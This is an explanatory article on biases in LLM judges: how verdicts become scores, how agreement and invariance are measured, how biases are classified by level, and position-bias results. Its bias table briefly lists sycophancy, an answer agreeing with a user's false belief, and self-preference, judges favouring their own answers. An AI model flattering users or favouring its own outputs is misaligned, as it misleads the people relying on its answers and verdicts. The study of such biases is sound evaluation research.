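# Judge-level, candidate-level and task-level biases in LLM evaluation

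## How a language model's verdicts become a score

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares text, usually answers written by other language models. Developers use them to rank chat assistants, test new systems and select good answers for training. This practice, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", spread from 2023 onwards because many questions people ask chat assistants have no single right answer, so a program cannot mark the replies against a key. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, do poorly on open questions, and human graders are slow and expensive.

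A judge's verdict can shift with features unrelated to an answer's quality, such as whether it comes first, how long it is or whether it includes a made-up citation. Such a feature is called a cue, and a systematic change it causes in the verdict is called a bias. Researchers variously trace these biases to the judging model, to the answers of the models being judged (the candidates) and to the task. All three explanations concern the same process, which starts with a prompt and ends with a score on a leaderboard.

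### What a judge reads and returns

In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, C₁ to Cₙ are the answers and R is the result. Judging is pointwise when n = 1, pairwise when n = 2, and list-wise when n > 2. The result can be a score for each answer, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses a pairwise item in which a user asks an assistant how far it is from Paris. One answer explains that an AI has no physical location, and the other is only "I am not sure how far I am from Paris." The judge receives an instruction, the user's question and the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The instruction comes almost word for word from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues,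 2023). It lists six factors (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) without weighting them, and tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a letter for A, B or, in the original version, a tie.

In the pointwise version by Zheng and colleagues, the judge sees one answer and rates it from 1 to 10 on the same six factors. Either version can include a reference answer, a known correct solution for the judge to compare against. Some newer judges write no text. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues studied instead return a probability for each allowed option, and the option with the higher probability is the verdict.

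The choice between pointwise and pairwise formats depends partly on how many judgements each needs. If 20 candidates answer 80 questions, pointwise scoring takes 1,600 judgements. Pairwise comparison takes 15,200, because the candidates form 190 pairs, and showing the judge each pair again with the answers in reverse order doubles that to 30,400. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes.

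### From verdicts to scores

Pointwise scores need only an average. If a candidate receives the scores s₁ to s_N, its mean score is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

MT-Bench, the question set Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 questions with two turns each, so N is 160. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B scored 2.61.

Pairwise verdicts give a win rate, the share of comparisons a candidate wins. With a tie counted as half a win, a common convention, it is

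W = (wins + ½ · ties) / comparisons.

Zheng and colleagues compute a model's win rate against each opponent separately and then average over the opponents, either including or excluding tied votes. They count a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both presentation orders, and they treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. Two evaluations with the same judge and answers can therefore report different win rates because they handle ties differently.

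A win rate also depends on who the opponents were. That does no harm when every candidate meets every other, but public leaderboards rarely have complete pairings, and many of them fit a Bradley–Terry rating instead. The model behind it, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each candidate i a positive strength πᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

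The fitted strengths are those that make the observed results most probable. Leaderboards usually show them on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 · log₁₀ π plus a constant, so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A candidate that beats another in 64% of comparisons then stands 100 points above it.

Suppose a judge compares three pairs of candidates 100 times each. X beats Y 60 times, Y beats Z 75 times, and W beats Z 70 times.

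| Candidate | Opponents | Win rate | Bradley–Terry rating (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 60% | 261 |
| Y | X, Z | 57.5% | 191 |
| W | Z | 70% | 147 |
| Z | Y, W | 27.5% | 0 |

W has the highest win rate because it faced only the weakest opponent, but its rating ranks third of four. The model also predicts that X would beat Z in about 82% of comparisons, although the two were never compared. This prediction assumes that a single number per candidate can account for every result, so it fails if X is poor at exactly the questions on which Z is good.

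### Checking a judge against labels

None of these scores shows whether the verdicts are right, so researchers also run the judge on test sets with known labels. What the labels record differs between test sets. MT-Bench comes with about 3,000 preference votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students. LLMBar, from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, so its labels record correctness in following instructions. The labels on JudgeBench's 350 items record objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, which *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes as preference pairs.

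A judge scores higher on a preference set if it shares the voters' tastes, whatever those tastes are. Zeng and colleagues give this as their reason for building LLMBar. In older sets they found pairs with no discernible difference in quality, where the label may reflect only a preference for the longer answer. Experts agree with each other on 94% of LLMBar's pairs, which Zeng and colleagues compare with 63% among the human voters on MT-Bench. The difference is smaller than these figures suggest because the 63% includes ties. With ties, random voters would agree a third of the time, but Zeng and colleagues quote the 63% against a baseline of 50%. Among votes without ties, the MT-Bench voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

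Cohen's kappa puts such figures on a common footing by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement, which follows from how often each rater uses each label. Take 100 pairs. A human prefers answer A in 60 of them and a judge prefers A in 70. They agree on 80 pairs, so pₒ = 0.80. Two raters with these habits who paid no attention to the answers would both say A in 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of cases and both say B in 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, which gives pₑ = 0.54. Kappa is then 0.26 / 0.46, or about 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

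Kappa fails when the correct answer is always in the same position. Norman and colleagues ran into this problem on RewardBench, where the standard way of loading the data puts every chosen answer in position A. The correct label is then always A, so chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is 0 for every judge, good or bad. After they randomised the positions, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

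Norman and colleagues make the larger claim that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to the chance correction, but the correction is too small to produce it. Their best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. At the chance agreement they use, one third, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because their raw agreement leaves out the items that humans called a tie and their kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to an agreement of 0.67 at that chance level, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues measured between GPT-4 and humans with ties counted. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the chance level and how ties were handled.

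### Telling a bias from noise

High agreement does not rule out a bias, since the cue may be rare in the test set or the voters may respond to it too. An invariance test checks for the bias directly by changing the cue, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the verdict changes. In the Paris item, Lukassen and colleagues append a sentence claiming that 90% of people think B, the weaker answer, is better. This changes neither answer, so the verdict should stay the same. In the sample reply they print, Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes that popularity is no measure of accuracy and still picks A.

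How well the test detects bias depends on how the answers are edited. Appending a sentence or swapping two answers leaves their original wording intact. Rewriting an answer in an angry tone may also make it less clear, so a judge that then marks it down could be right to do so. When an edit damages an answer's reasoning, an unchanged verdict is the sign of a problem, because the judge has missed the damage.

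There is a further complication. Language models often pick their words partly at random, and a judge may change its mind when it simply receives the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send every original prompt twice and compute two shares. The consistency rate CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same on plain repetition. The robustness rate RR is the share that stay the same after the cue. The difference is the excess,

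E = CR − RR.

With a consistency rate (CR) of 0.95 and a robustness rate (RR) of 0.80, 20 of 100 verdicts change with the cue and 5 change on repetition alone, so the excess is 0.15. The robustness rate alone can be misleading. A judge with CR = 0.90 and RR = 0.86 looks more easily swayed than one with CR = 1.00 and RR = 0.92, but its excess is 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the other judge. Consistency alone can also be misleading, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

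The excess leans towards caution. Let q be the share of verdicts that the cue flips and r the share that chance flips. Only two verdicts are possible, so a verdict that both of them flip ends up where it started, and the comparison misses it. If cue and chance act independently,

E = q(1 − 2r).

In the example, r is 0.05 and the excess E is 0.15. If the cue and chance flip verdicts independently, dividing E by 1 − 2r gives q, the share of verdicts the cue flips, as about 0.167. Lukassen and colleagues don't make this correction, because both kinds of flip probably fall on the same close calls and the correction could then overshoot. Even without independence, E equals q − 2s, where s is the share of prompts on which both act, so E cannot exceed q. This bound assumes that chance flips as many verdicts on the changed prompts as on the repeated ones, which would be false if the cue turned firm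 verdicts into close calls.

An excess can also come from a small or unlucky sample of items, or be real but too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only when the lower end of the 95% interval around E is above 0.05, a criterion they acknowledge is a judgement call.

### Where the cue sits

The excess is a count of changed verdicts, whether or not they changed for the worse. Whether a change makes a verdict worse depends on how the judge reacts to the cue and which answer carries it. A judge that favors the cue does harm only when the worse answer carries it, while a judge that penalizes the cue does harm only when the better answer carries it.

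Invented citations can distort a test of LLM judges. Without citations, the five 2026 LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested pick the better answer in a median of 67% of pairs. A fake citation on the worse answer raises that median to 89%, and one on the better answer lowers it to 31%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo reacts the other way. It picks the better answer in 59% of pairs without citations, 47% with a fake citation on the worse answer, and 65% with one on the better answer. A benchmark that placed fake citations only on worse answers would make GPT-3.5 Turbo look biased and the other five judges look excellent, although the citations influence all six. Distrusting a citation may not be a fault when the citation is fake, and some of these are implausible on their face. A test with real sources would settle the question.

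A test that pads only the worse answer can miss the effect of length on judges. On questions where the same five judges already pick the better answer 97% of the time, padding the worse answer moves the median to 98%, while padding the better answer lowers it to 85%.

The order of the answers can mislead in the same way. CALM, the collection of bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues drew on, always shows the better answer first, so a judge that prefers the first answer would look accurate. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which make up 319 of its 419 pairs, the worse answer tends to have the more polished style. These pairs reveal a bias toward polish, but would inflate the score of a judge biased against it. Lukassen and colleagues show the better answer first in half of their items and add citations, padding and emotional tone to each answer in turn.

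## Sorting biases by where they arise

Later lists of judge biases usually begin with three that Zheng and colleagues named in the 2023 MT-Bench paper. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Verbosity bias, also called length bias, is a tendency to favour a long answer even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate. Self-enhancement bias, also called self-preference, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology.

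To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and then reversed their order in the prompt. For length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list, with no new information, in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each judged the padded version better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in only two. It is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, so for self-preference they compared the judges' win rates with those from human voters. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one, but both also favoured other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the bias exists.

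Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt to test for position bias, changed an answer to test for length bias, and compared judges to test for self-preference. They did not classify biases by these differences, but a later study of position bias nearly did.

### Five factors behind position bias

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024; conference version December 2025) divides the factors that might affect position bias into judge-level, candidate-level and task-level ones. The 15 main judges came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and judged every pair of answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, they compared each of 30 candidates' answers with Vicuna-13B's on 80 questions in eight categories. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, they compared ten candidates' answers with human-written ones on 14 tasks of eight questions each.

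That makes 22 tasks and 7,040 judgements per judge, or about 105,600 for 15 judges. The abstract reports over 150,000. That figure probably includes seven more open models from an appendix, since 22 judges would make 154,880 judgements.

Shi and colleagues collected the verdicts first and looked for explanations afterwards. They used stepwise regression, which adds and removes explanatory variables one at a time and keeps a change if it lowers the Akaike information criterion,

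AIC = 2k − 2 log L.

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the model, so adding a variable that explains too little makes the score worse. They ran the regression once for position consistency (how often a judge picks the same answer after an order swap) and once for preference fairness (which position the judge favours).

The table below lists their five factors and two other variables that entered the regression. The percentages show how much removing one variable from the final model increases the unexplained variation, calculated from their published sums of squares for both benchmarks together. A dash means the variable is not in the final model.

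| Factor | Level in Shi and colleagues | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge family | Judge | 34% | 32% |
| Quality gap | Candidate | 13% | 4% |
| Answer length | Candidate and task | – | 0.3% |
| Question length | Task | – | – |
| Prompt length | Candidate and task | – | – |
| Candidate identity | Not among the five | 3% | – |
| Task category | Not among the five | 2% | 6% |

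The judge matters most in both columns. However, the regression variable has 13 degrees of freedom, which fits 14 individual judges, not four families. The regression is therefore good evidence that judges differ but weaker evidence that family explains the difference. The judge's importance relative to the quality gap also depends on the benchmark. On MT-Bench alone, removing either one raises the unexplained variation in consistency by about 25%. On DevBench, removing the judge raises it by 153%, compared with 24% for the quality gap.

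The quality gap is also a problem, because Shi and colleagues compute it from the same verdicts whose consistency they want to explain. In pairwise judging, their gap is |W − ½|, where W is the candidate's win rate with ties and conflicting verdicts counted as half a win, so each conflicting verdict pulls W towards ½. A candidate with consistent verdicts on 40% of its pairs cannot have a gap above 0.2, whatever the real difference in quality. Some of the link between close pairs and position bias therefore comes from the way the gap is calculated.

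The levels in Shi and colleagues apply only to position bias, and they help explain why it is larger in some comparisons than in others. Using them to sort length bias, self-preference and other biases extends the original scheme.

A second extension of their scheme adds the reference answer and the choice between pairwise and pointwise judging to the task level. On MT-Bench, their tasks are kinds of question, such as coding or roleplay. On DevBench, they also separate tasks by criterion, so judging a diagram's complexity and judging its faithfulness count as different tasks.

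Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, express an evaluation as a function of four inputs: the form of judgement, the criteria, the item to judge and any references. The evaluator chooses all of these except the item. Some biases can arise only with certain forms of judgement. Lukassen and colleagues note that five of the nine bias tests they took from CALM do not apply to reward models. Those five tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label, whereas reward models typically score each answer alone.

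### What the rival classifications sort by

Other researchers have grouped the same biases differently. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, separate general biases, which also appear when language models do other work, from those specific to judging. They count self-preference, cultural bias and bias against demographic groups as general, and position, length, style and concreteness bias as specific to judging. On this view, reducing general biases should require better underlying models, while biases specific to judging should require targeted fixes and are unlikely to disappear as models improve.

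Li, Dong and colleagues sort biases into four groups. The presentation-related group includes position and length bias. The social group covers deference to authority, majorities, well-known model names and group identity. The content group covers emotional tone, frequent words and context, and the cognitive group includes overconfidence, self-preference and distraction by irrelevant details. Most of these groups are based on what a bias resembles, which gives an evaluator little help in deciding what to change.

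*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a test collection that lists twelve types of bias. A second table marks whether each type concerns the answers, their meaning or the instructions. This nearly sorts the biases by level, but the table has no column for the judge.

JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), sorts twelve types of bias into four dimensions by the kind of cue involved. Seven types fall under superficial quality: length, citations, formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and needless detail. The other dimensions are context, presentation and diversity. An older benchmark, CoBBLEr, has a simpler division, which *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises as implicit biases, such as order and length, and induced biases, such as those prompted by a claim about majority opinion.

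The same bias can land in quite different company:

| Classification | Sorts by | Position bias | Length bias | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Whether it appears outside judging | Judging only | Judging only | General |
| Li, Dong and colleagues | What the influence resembles | Presentation | Presentation | Cognitive |
| Ye and colleagues | Part of the prompt concerned | Answers | Answers | No column |
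| Zhou and colleagues | Kind of cue | Presentation | Superficial quality | Absent |

The lists by Ye and Zhou and their colleagues are probably more useful than the three levels for writing a test suite, because a tester can see from each type of bias what to edit. The levels are more useful when a leaderboard looks wrong and someone must decide whether to replace the judge, control for a property of the answers or rewrite the instructions.

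Zhou and colleagues also draw a line that any classification needs. They write a verdict as

J = f(Q, Z, C),

where Q is the quality of the answers, Z is their irrelevant properties and C is the surrounding context. A bias is a response to Z or C while Q stays the same. A judge that misreads Q because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly makes an error, which is a different problem. On this definition the "fallacy oversight" in CALM, a failure to notice bad logic in an answer, isn't a bias.

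The line can be hard to draw. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined pairs of solutions to mathematical problems in which exactly one was correct. Judges did better when the correct solution came from the stronger candidate, and their accuracy correlated closely with the gap in strength between the candidates (r² above 0.78). The paper infers a bias towards stronger models and suggests that their more convincing style misleads the judge. But a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, in which case the judge is misjudging quality. Editing the style of the wrong solutions while keeping their mistakes would help to distinguish these explanations.

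### Changing one thing at a time

To find the level at which a bias arises, an evaluator holds two of the judge, the answer and the task fixed and varies the third. The evaluator can send identical prompts to another judge, edit an irrelevant property of an answer, or keep the judge and the answers and change the rubric, the reference answer or the form of judgement. An invariance test edits the instructions or the answers, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes bias in terms of the same two kinds of change, but finding the level of a bias also requires changing the judge.

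The question is harder to vary on its own, because a new question needs new answers. In Shi and colleagues' task categories, for example, coding questions come with coding answers, so a difference between the coding and writing results could come from either the questions or the answers.

Many biases respond to more than one of these changes. In the repeated-list test, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 cut the failures from 21 to two, and deleting the extra list would have left nothing to fail on. Every bias depends on how sensitive the judge is, so sensitivity alone can't decide the level, or every bias would be judge-level. A workable rule is to look at who supplies the cue:

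- If the answers bring it with them, the bias is candidate-level.
- If the evaluator's instructions, labels or procedure add something avoidable, it is task-level.
- If the verdict still shifts when neither of these applies, it is judge-level.

Position bias is judge-level under this rule because one answer has to come first in any pairwise prompt.

Labels giving an answer's source, date or author are task-level cues, since an evaluator can leave them out. Marioriyad and Rohban (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash that an answer came from an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, without changing the rest of the prompt. Both judges favoured experts most, followed by humans, language models and unknown sources. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the method to labels for the author's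 gender and education.

The simplest judge-level bias is leniency. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines it for checklist marking as the average of the judge's total minus the true total. If an answer meets six of ten criteria and the judge credits it with seven, the judge is one point too lenient on that answer.

The next table applies the rule to sixteen biases. Most of the examples are adapted from CALM and JudgeBiasBench. The last column is inferred from how each score is computed. Most of the levels are also inferred this way, because the regression by Shi and colleagues covers only position bias.

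| Bias | Level | Example | Metric most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Judge | The judge picks whichever of two similar answers comes first | Position consistency |
| Leniency | Judge | The judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet | Mean pointwise score |
| Self-preference | Judge and candidate | The judge rates its own answers higher than equally good ones | Win rate of the judge's own family |
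| Length | Candidate | An answer repeats its list in other words | Win rate |
| Authority | Candidate | A wrong answer cites an invented book | Win rate |
| Formatting | Candidate | A wrong answer has a bold heading | Win rate |
| Assertiveness | Candidate | A wrong answer begins with "Undoubtedly" | Win rate |
| Sentiment | Candidate | An answer is cheerful or regretful about a plain fact | Win rate |
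| Concreteness | Candidate | A wrong answer adds needless decimals | Agreement with correctness labels |
| Sycophancy | Candidate and task | The user states a false belief and the answer agrees | Agreement with correctness labels |
| Bandwagon | Task | The prompt claims that 90% of people prefer one answer | Robustness rate |
| Distraction | Task | The prompt mentions that one assistant loves pasta | Robustness rate |
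| Source label | Task | The prompt attributes one answer to an expert | Win rate |
| Group identity | Task or candidate | The prompt, or the answer itself, reveals the author's gender or race | Win rate by group |
| Refinement | Task | The judge sees the earlier draft that an answer improves on | Mean pointwise score |
| Step-by-step judging | Task | The judge must solve the question before comparing the answers | Cohen's kappa |

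Candidate-level cues mostly affect win rates because the same candidates tend to show them repeatedly. If a model usually writes long answers, a judge's length bias can affect most of its comparisons. A judge's leniency raises every mean score but leaves the candidates' order unchanged if the judge is equally lenient with all of them.

Group identity can be placed at either of two levels because researchers test it in two ways. Ye and colleagues state the author's identity in the instructions, where an evaluator can delete it. Zhou and colleagues describe identity cues within the answers, which remain part of the text being judged.

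### Biases that fit more than one level

Self-preference requires a particular pairing of judge and candidate. Replacing either one removes it, so the test points to both levels. It is the only one of CALM's twelve bias types that Ye and colleagues mark as not concerning the answers, their meaning or the instructions. Its boundaries are also uncertain, since *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) mentions both bias from similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the answer, and favouritism towards specific models.

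Educational testing has a standard way to separate the contributions of examiner, examinee and task. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes, predicts scores from ability, difficulty and additional factors such as the severity of the rater. In its simplest form the log-odds of success are

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty − severity.

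This can represent a strict judge, but a judge that is strict with everyone except its own family needs a term for the pairing. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses a model with such terms. It writes the score of candidate s on question i from judge j as

X = μ + ν_s + ν_i + ν_j + ν_si + ν_sj + ν_ij + ν_sij + noise.

Leniency belongs in the judge term ν_j, and self-preference belongs in the judge-candidate pairing term ν_sj. The pairing term contributes σ²_sj / n_j to the error variance, where σ²_sj is the variance of the pairing term and n_j is the number of judges. This contribution doesn't depend on the number of questions, so a longer benchmark cannot reduce it.

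The two levels are hard to separate. Suppose model A, acting as judge, gives itself 8.4 and model B 7.8, while B gives A 7.9 and itself 8.1. A leads by 0.6 by its own scores and trails by 0.2 by B's, a difference of 0.8. If both models favour themselves equally, each adds 0.4 to its own score and A is really better by 0.2. If only A favours itself, it adds the whole 0.8 and B is really better by 0.2. Telling these cases apart requires human labels or a judge unrelated to either model.

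The same model cannot detect candidate-level bias. If every judge likes bold headings, using them raises a candidate's scores from all judges alike, and ν_s includes that gain along with the candidate's real quality. Comparing more judges with the same preference will not reveal the bias, but editing the headings and scoring the responses again will.

Shi and colleagues list answer length under two levels in their factor table because both the candidate and the question affect it. Suppose candidate X writes 240 words on one question and 600 on another, while candidate Y writes 200 and 500. The change of question makes both candidates' answers two and a half times as long, and the difference between candidates makes X's answers 20% longer than Y's. Only the 20% can give X a length advantage, because both answer the same questions. Average length across questions may still matter, for instance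 if judges handle long prompts less consistently. Prompt length depends on the candidate, the question and the evaluator's instructions.

The quality gap is also hard to classify. Shi and colleagues place it at the candidate level because it comes from the answers. But it isn't a cue, since a good judge should respond to quality. It also belongs to a pair of answers, so the same answer can be in a close pair or a lopsided one depending on its opponent. The number of close pairs depends partly on task design, because the evaluator chooses the opponents and the questions. An easy question that everyone answers well, for example, produces many close pairs.

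Position bias depends on both the order of the answers in the prompt and the judge's sensitivity to that order. It can also be unclear whether the judge is responding to position or to a label, because the first answer usually also has the first label. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 went from favouring the first answer in 75% of cases to 11%, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

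A bias can be fixed at a different level from the one where it arises. Position bias arises in the judge, but an evaluator can show each pair in both orders so that neither candidate benefits from its position. Swapping the order does not correct length bias, because the longer answer is just as long in either position.

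## The case for blaming the judge: order effects

Suppose two judges read the same question and the same two answers, then read them again with the answers in reverse order. One judge prefers the same answer both times, and the other changes its preference. Both judges read the same text, so neither the question nor the answers can explain why only one changed. On this view, the defect is in the judge, and using a better judge would remove it.

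Position bias suits this argument better than any other bias, because an answer cannot improve by moving from second place to first.

Judges can differ greatly in their sensitivity to order. In the DevBench comparisons by Shi and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B picked the same answer in both orders in 89% of pairs, compared with 23% for Claude 3 Haiku.

### Three measures of order sensitivity

Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs that return the judge's most common verdict on a prompt, averaged over prompts:

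RS = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxₖ(Cⱼₖ) / nⱼ.

Here the judge reads prompt j a total of nⱼ times and returns verdict k in Cⱼₖ of them. Shi and colleagues used three runs per prompt. A judge that tossed a fair coin between the two answers would score 0.75 on average, because three tosses always produce a majority, so 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. With three runs and two possible verdicts, the expected share of verdicts that change on plain repetition is 2(1 − RS), so a stability of 0.96 means that about 8% change.

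Position consistency (PC) is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.

Preference fairness (PF) records which side the judge favours when it is inconsistent. Let p be the number of pairs on which it picks the first answer both times, and r the number on which it picks the second both times. The raw score is

PF_raw = r · r/(r + p) − p · p/(r + p),

which Shi and colleagues rescale to run from −1 (always the first answer) to +1 (always the second).

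For example, a judge might compare 100 pairs of answers in both orders and pick the same answer both times for 70 pairs, whichever answer comes first for 24 and whichever comes second for 6. Its position consistency is then 0.70. It favours the first position in 80% of the 30 inconsistent pairs and the second in 20%, so its raw fairness score is 6 × 0.2 − 24 × 0.8 = −18. Raw scores can range from −100 to 100, so the normalised fairness score is −0.18.

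Shi and colleagues present this score as a combination of two older measures, but for pairs the formula reduces to (r − p)/n, where n is the number of pairs. This is the share of pairs favouring the second answer minus the share favouring the first. Its absolute value cannot exceed 1 − PC. A fairness of zero does not show that a judge is consistent. If the 30 inconsistent pairs split 15 to 15, fairness would be 0, but the judge would still have changed its verdict on 30% of pairs. Random noise has the same effect, because it produces both kinds of conflict equally often.

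### What the scores showed

The table gives the scores for 14 of the 15 main judges. It leaves out Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed to return a usable verdict in 96% of DevBench comparisons. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are not a guide to choosing a judge now.

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
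|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
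| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfectly fair on MT-Bench, with a fairness score of 0.01, but it scored 0.22 on DevBench. Its consistency on DevBench was 0.76, so the largest fairness score it could have had there was 0.24. In nearly all the cases where swapping the answers changed its verdict, it favored whichever answer came second.

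Part of the difference between judges is noise. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when their order was swapped, and its stability implies that about 6% of verdicts would have changed on repetition alone. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures are 43% and about 22%. The excess is roughly 12 points for GPT-4 and 21 for Haiku, a smaller difference than the raw consistency scores suggest. These figures are rough because Shi and colleagues measured stability on a smaller sample of pairs and some verdicts may have been ties. Noise explains much less on DevBench, where Haiku changed its verdict on 77% of swapped pairs, compared with about 20% expected from repetition.

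A later comparison found the same spread among newer models. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave thirteen judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of pairs and Claude 3 Haiku on 27.9%. GPT-5-Chat, at 14.3%, did slightly worse than the small open model Qwen3-4B, at 12.6%. Their measure doesn't separate noise from position bias, so it can't show how much of the spread comes from order.

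In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models each compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 questions (72%, p = 0.024), and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59%, p = 0.458). Yagubyan interprets this as a judge-dependent bias toward the first answer.

The result is weak evidence for that. Answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini, so a preference for its own answers could produce the same count. Yagubyan says that the order was randomised across the 50 runs. If it was, a judge with a firm preference for one answer would pick the first position about half the time, but on the median question only 4% of verdicts went against the majority. "A" therefore most likely refers to a particular answer rather than a position in the prompt, in which case the 72% measures position only if the order was in fact fixed. The two judges also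 differ by just four questions out of 29, which could easily be chance.

### Three candidates instead of two

Shi and colleagues also had four judges choose the best of three answers on MT-Bench. Each judge saw the answers in three orders, with every answer appearing once in each position, and a judgment counted as consistent only if the judge picked the same winner all three times. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 0.70 with two answers to 0.34 with three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 0.82 to 0.67, GPT-4o's from 0.76 to 0.68 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.62 to 0.55.

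Much of the fall occurs because the test with three answers is stricter. A judge choosing at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but on only one in nine lists of three. After correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does, and ignoring ties, GPT-3.5 Turbo still drops from 0.40 to 0.26, Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changes (0.64 to 0.63), and the other two improve. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly became more sensitive to order, and it also failed to return a usable verdict in 12% of the lists.

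Longer lists may still be a problem. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), language models asked to pick one correct option chose early ones more often as the list grew. The preference remained when the options were numbered in reverse, so the models were responding to position rather than to low numbers. These tasks involved selecting an option, not judging answer quality.

### Do related judges behave alike?

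If position bias comes from how developers build and train a model, related models might share it. Shi and colleagues looked for this by counting how often two judges gave the same verdict. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o agreed with each other on more than 70% of MT-Bench items with ties included and more than 85% without. GPT-3.5 Turbo disagreed with them on around 40% of items.

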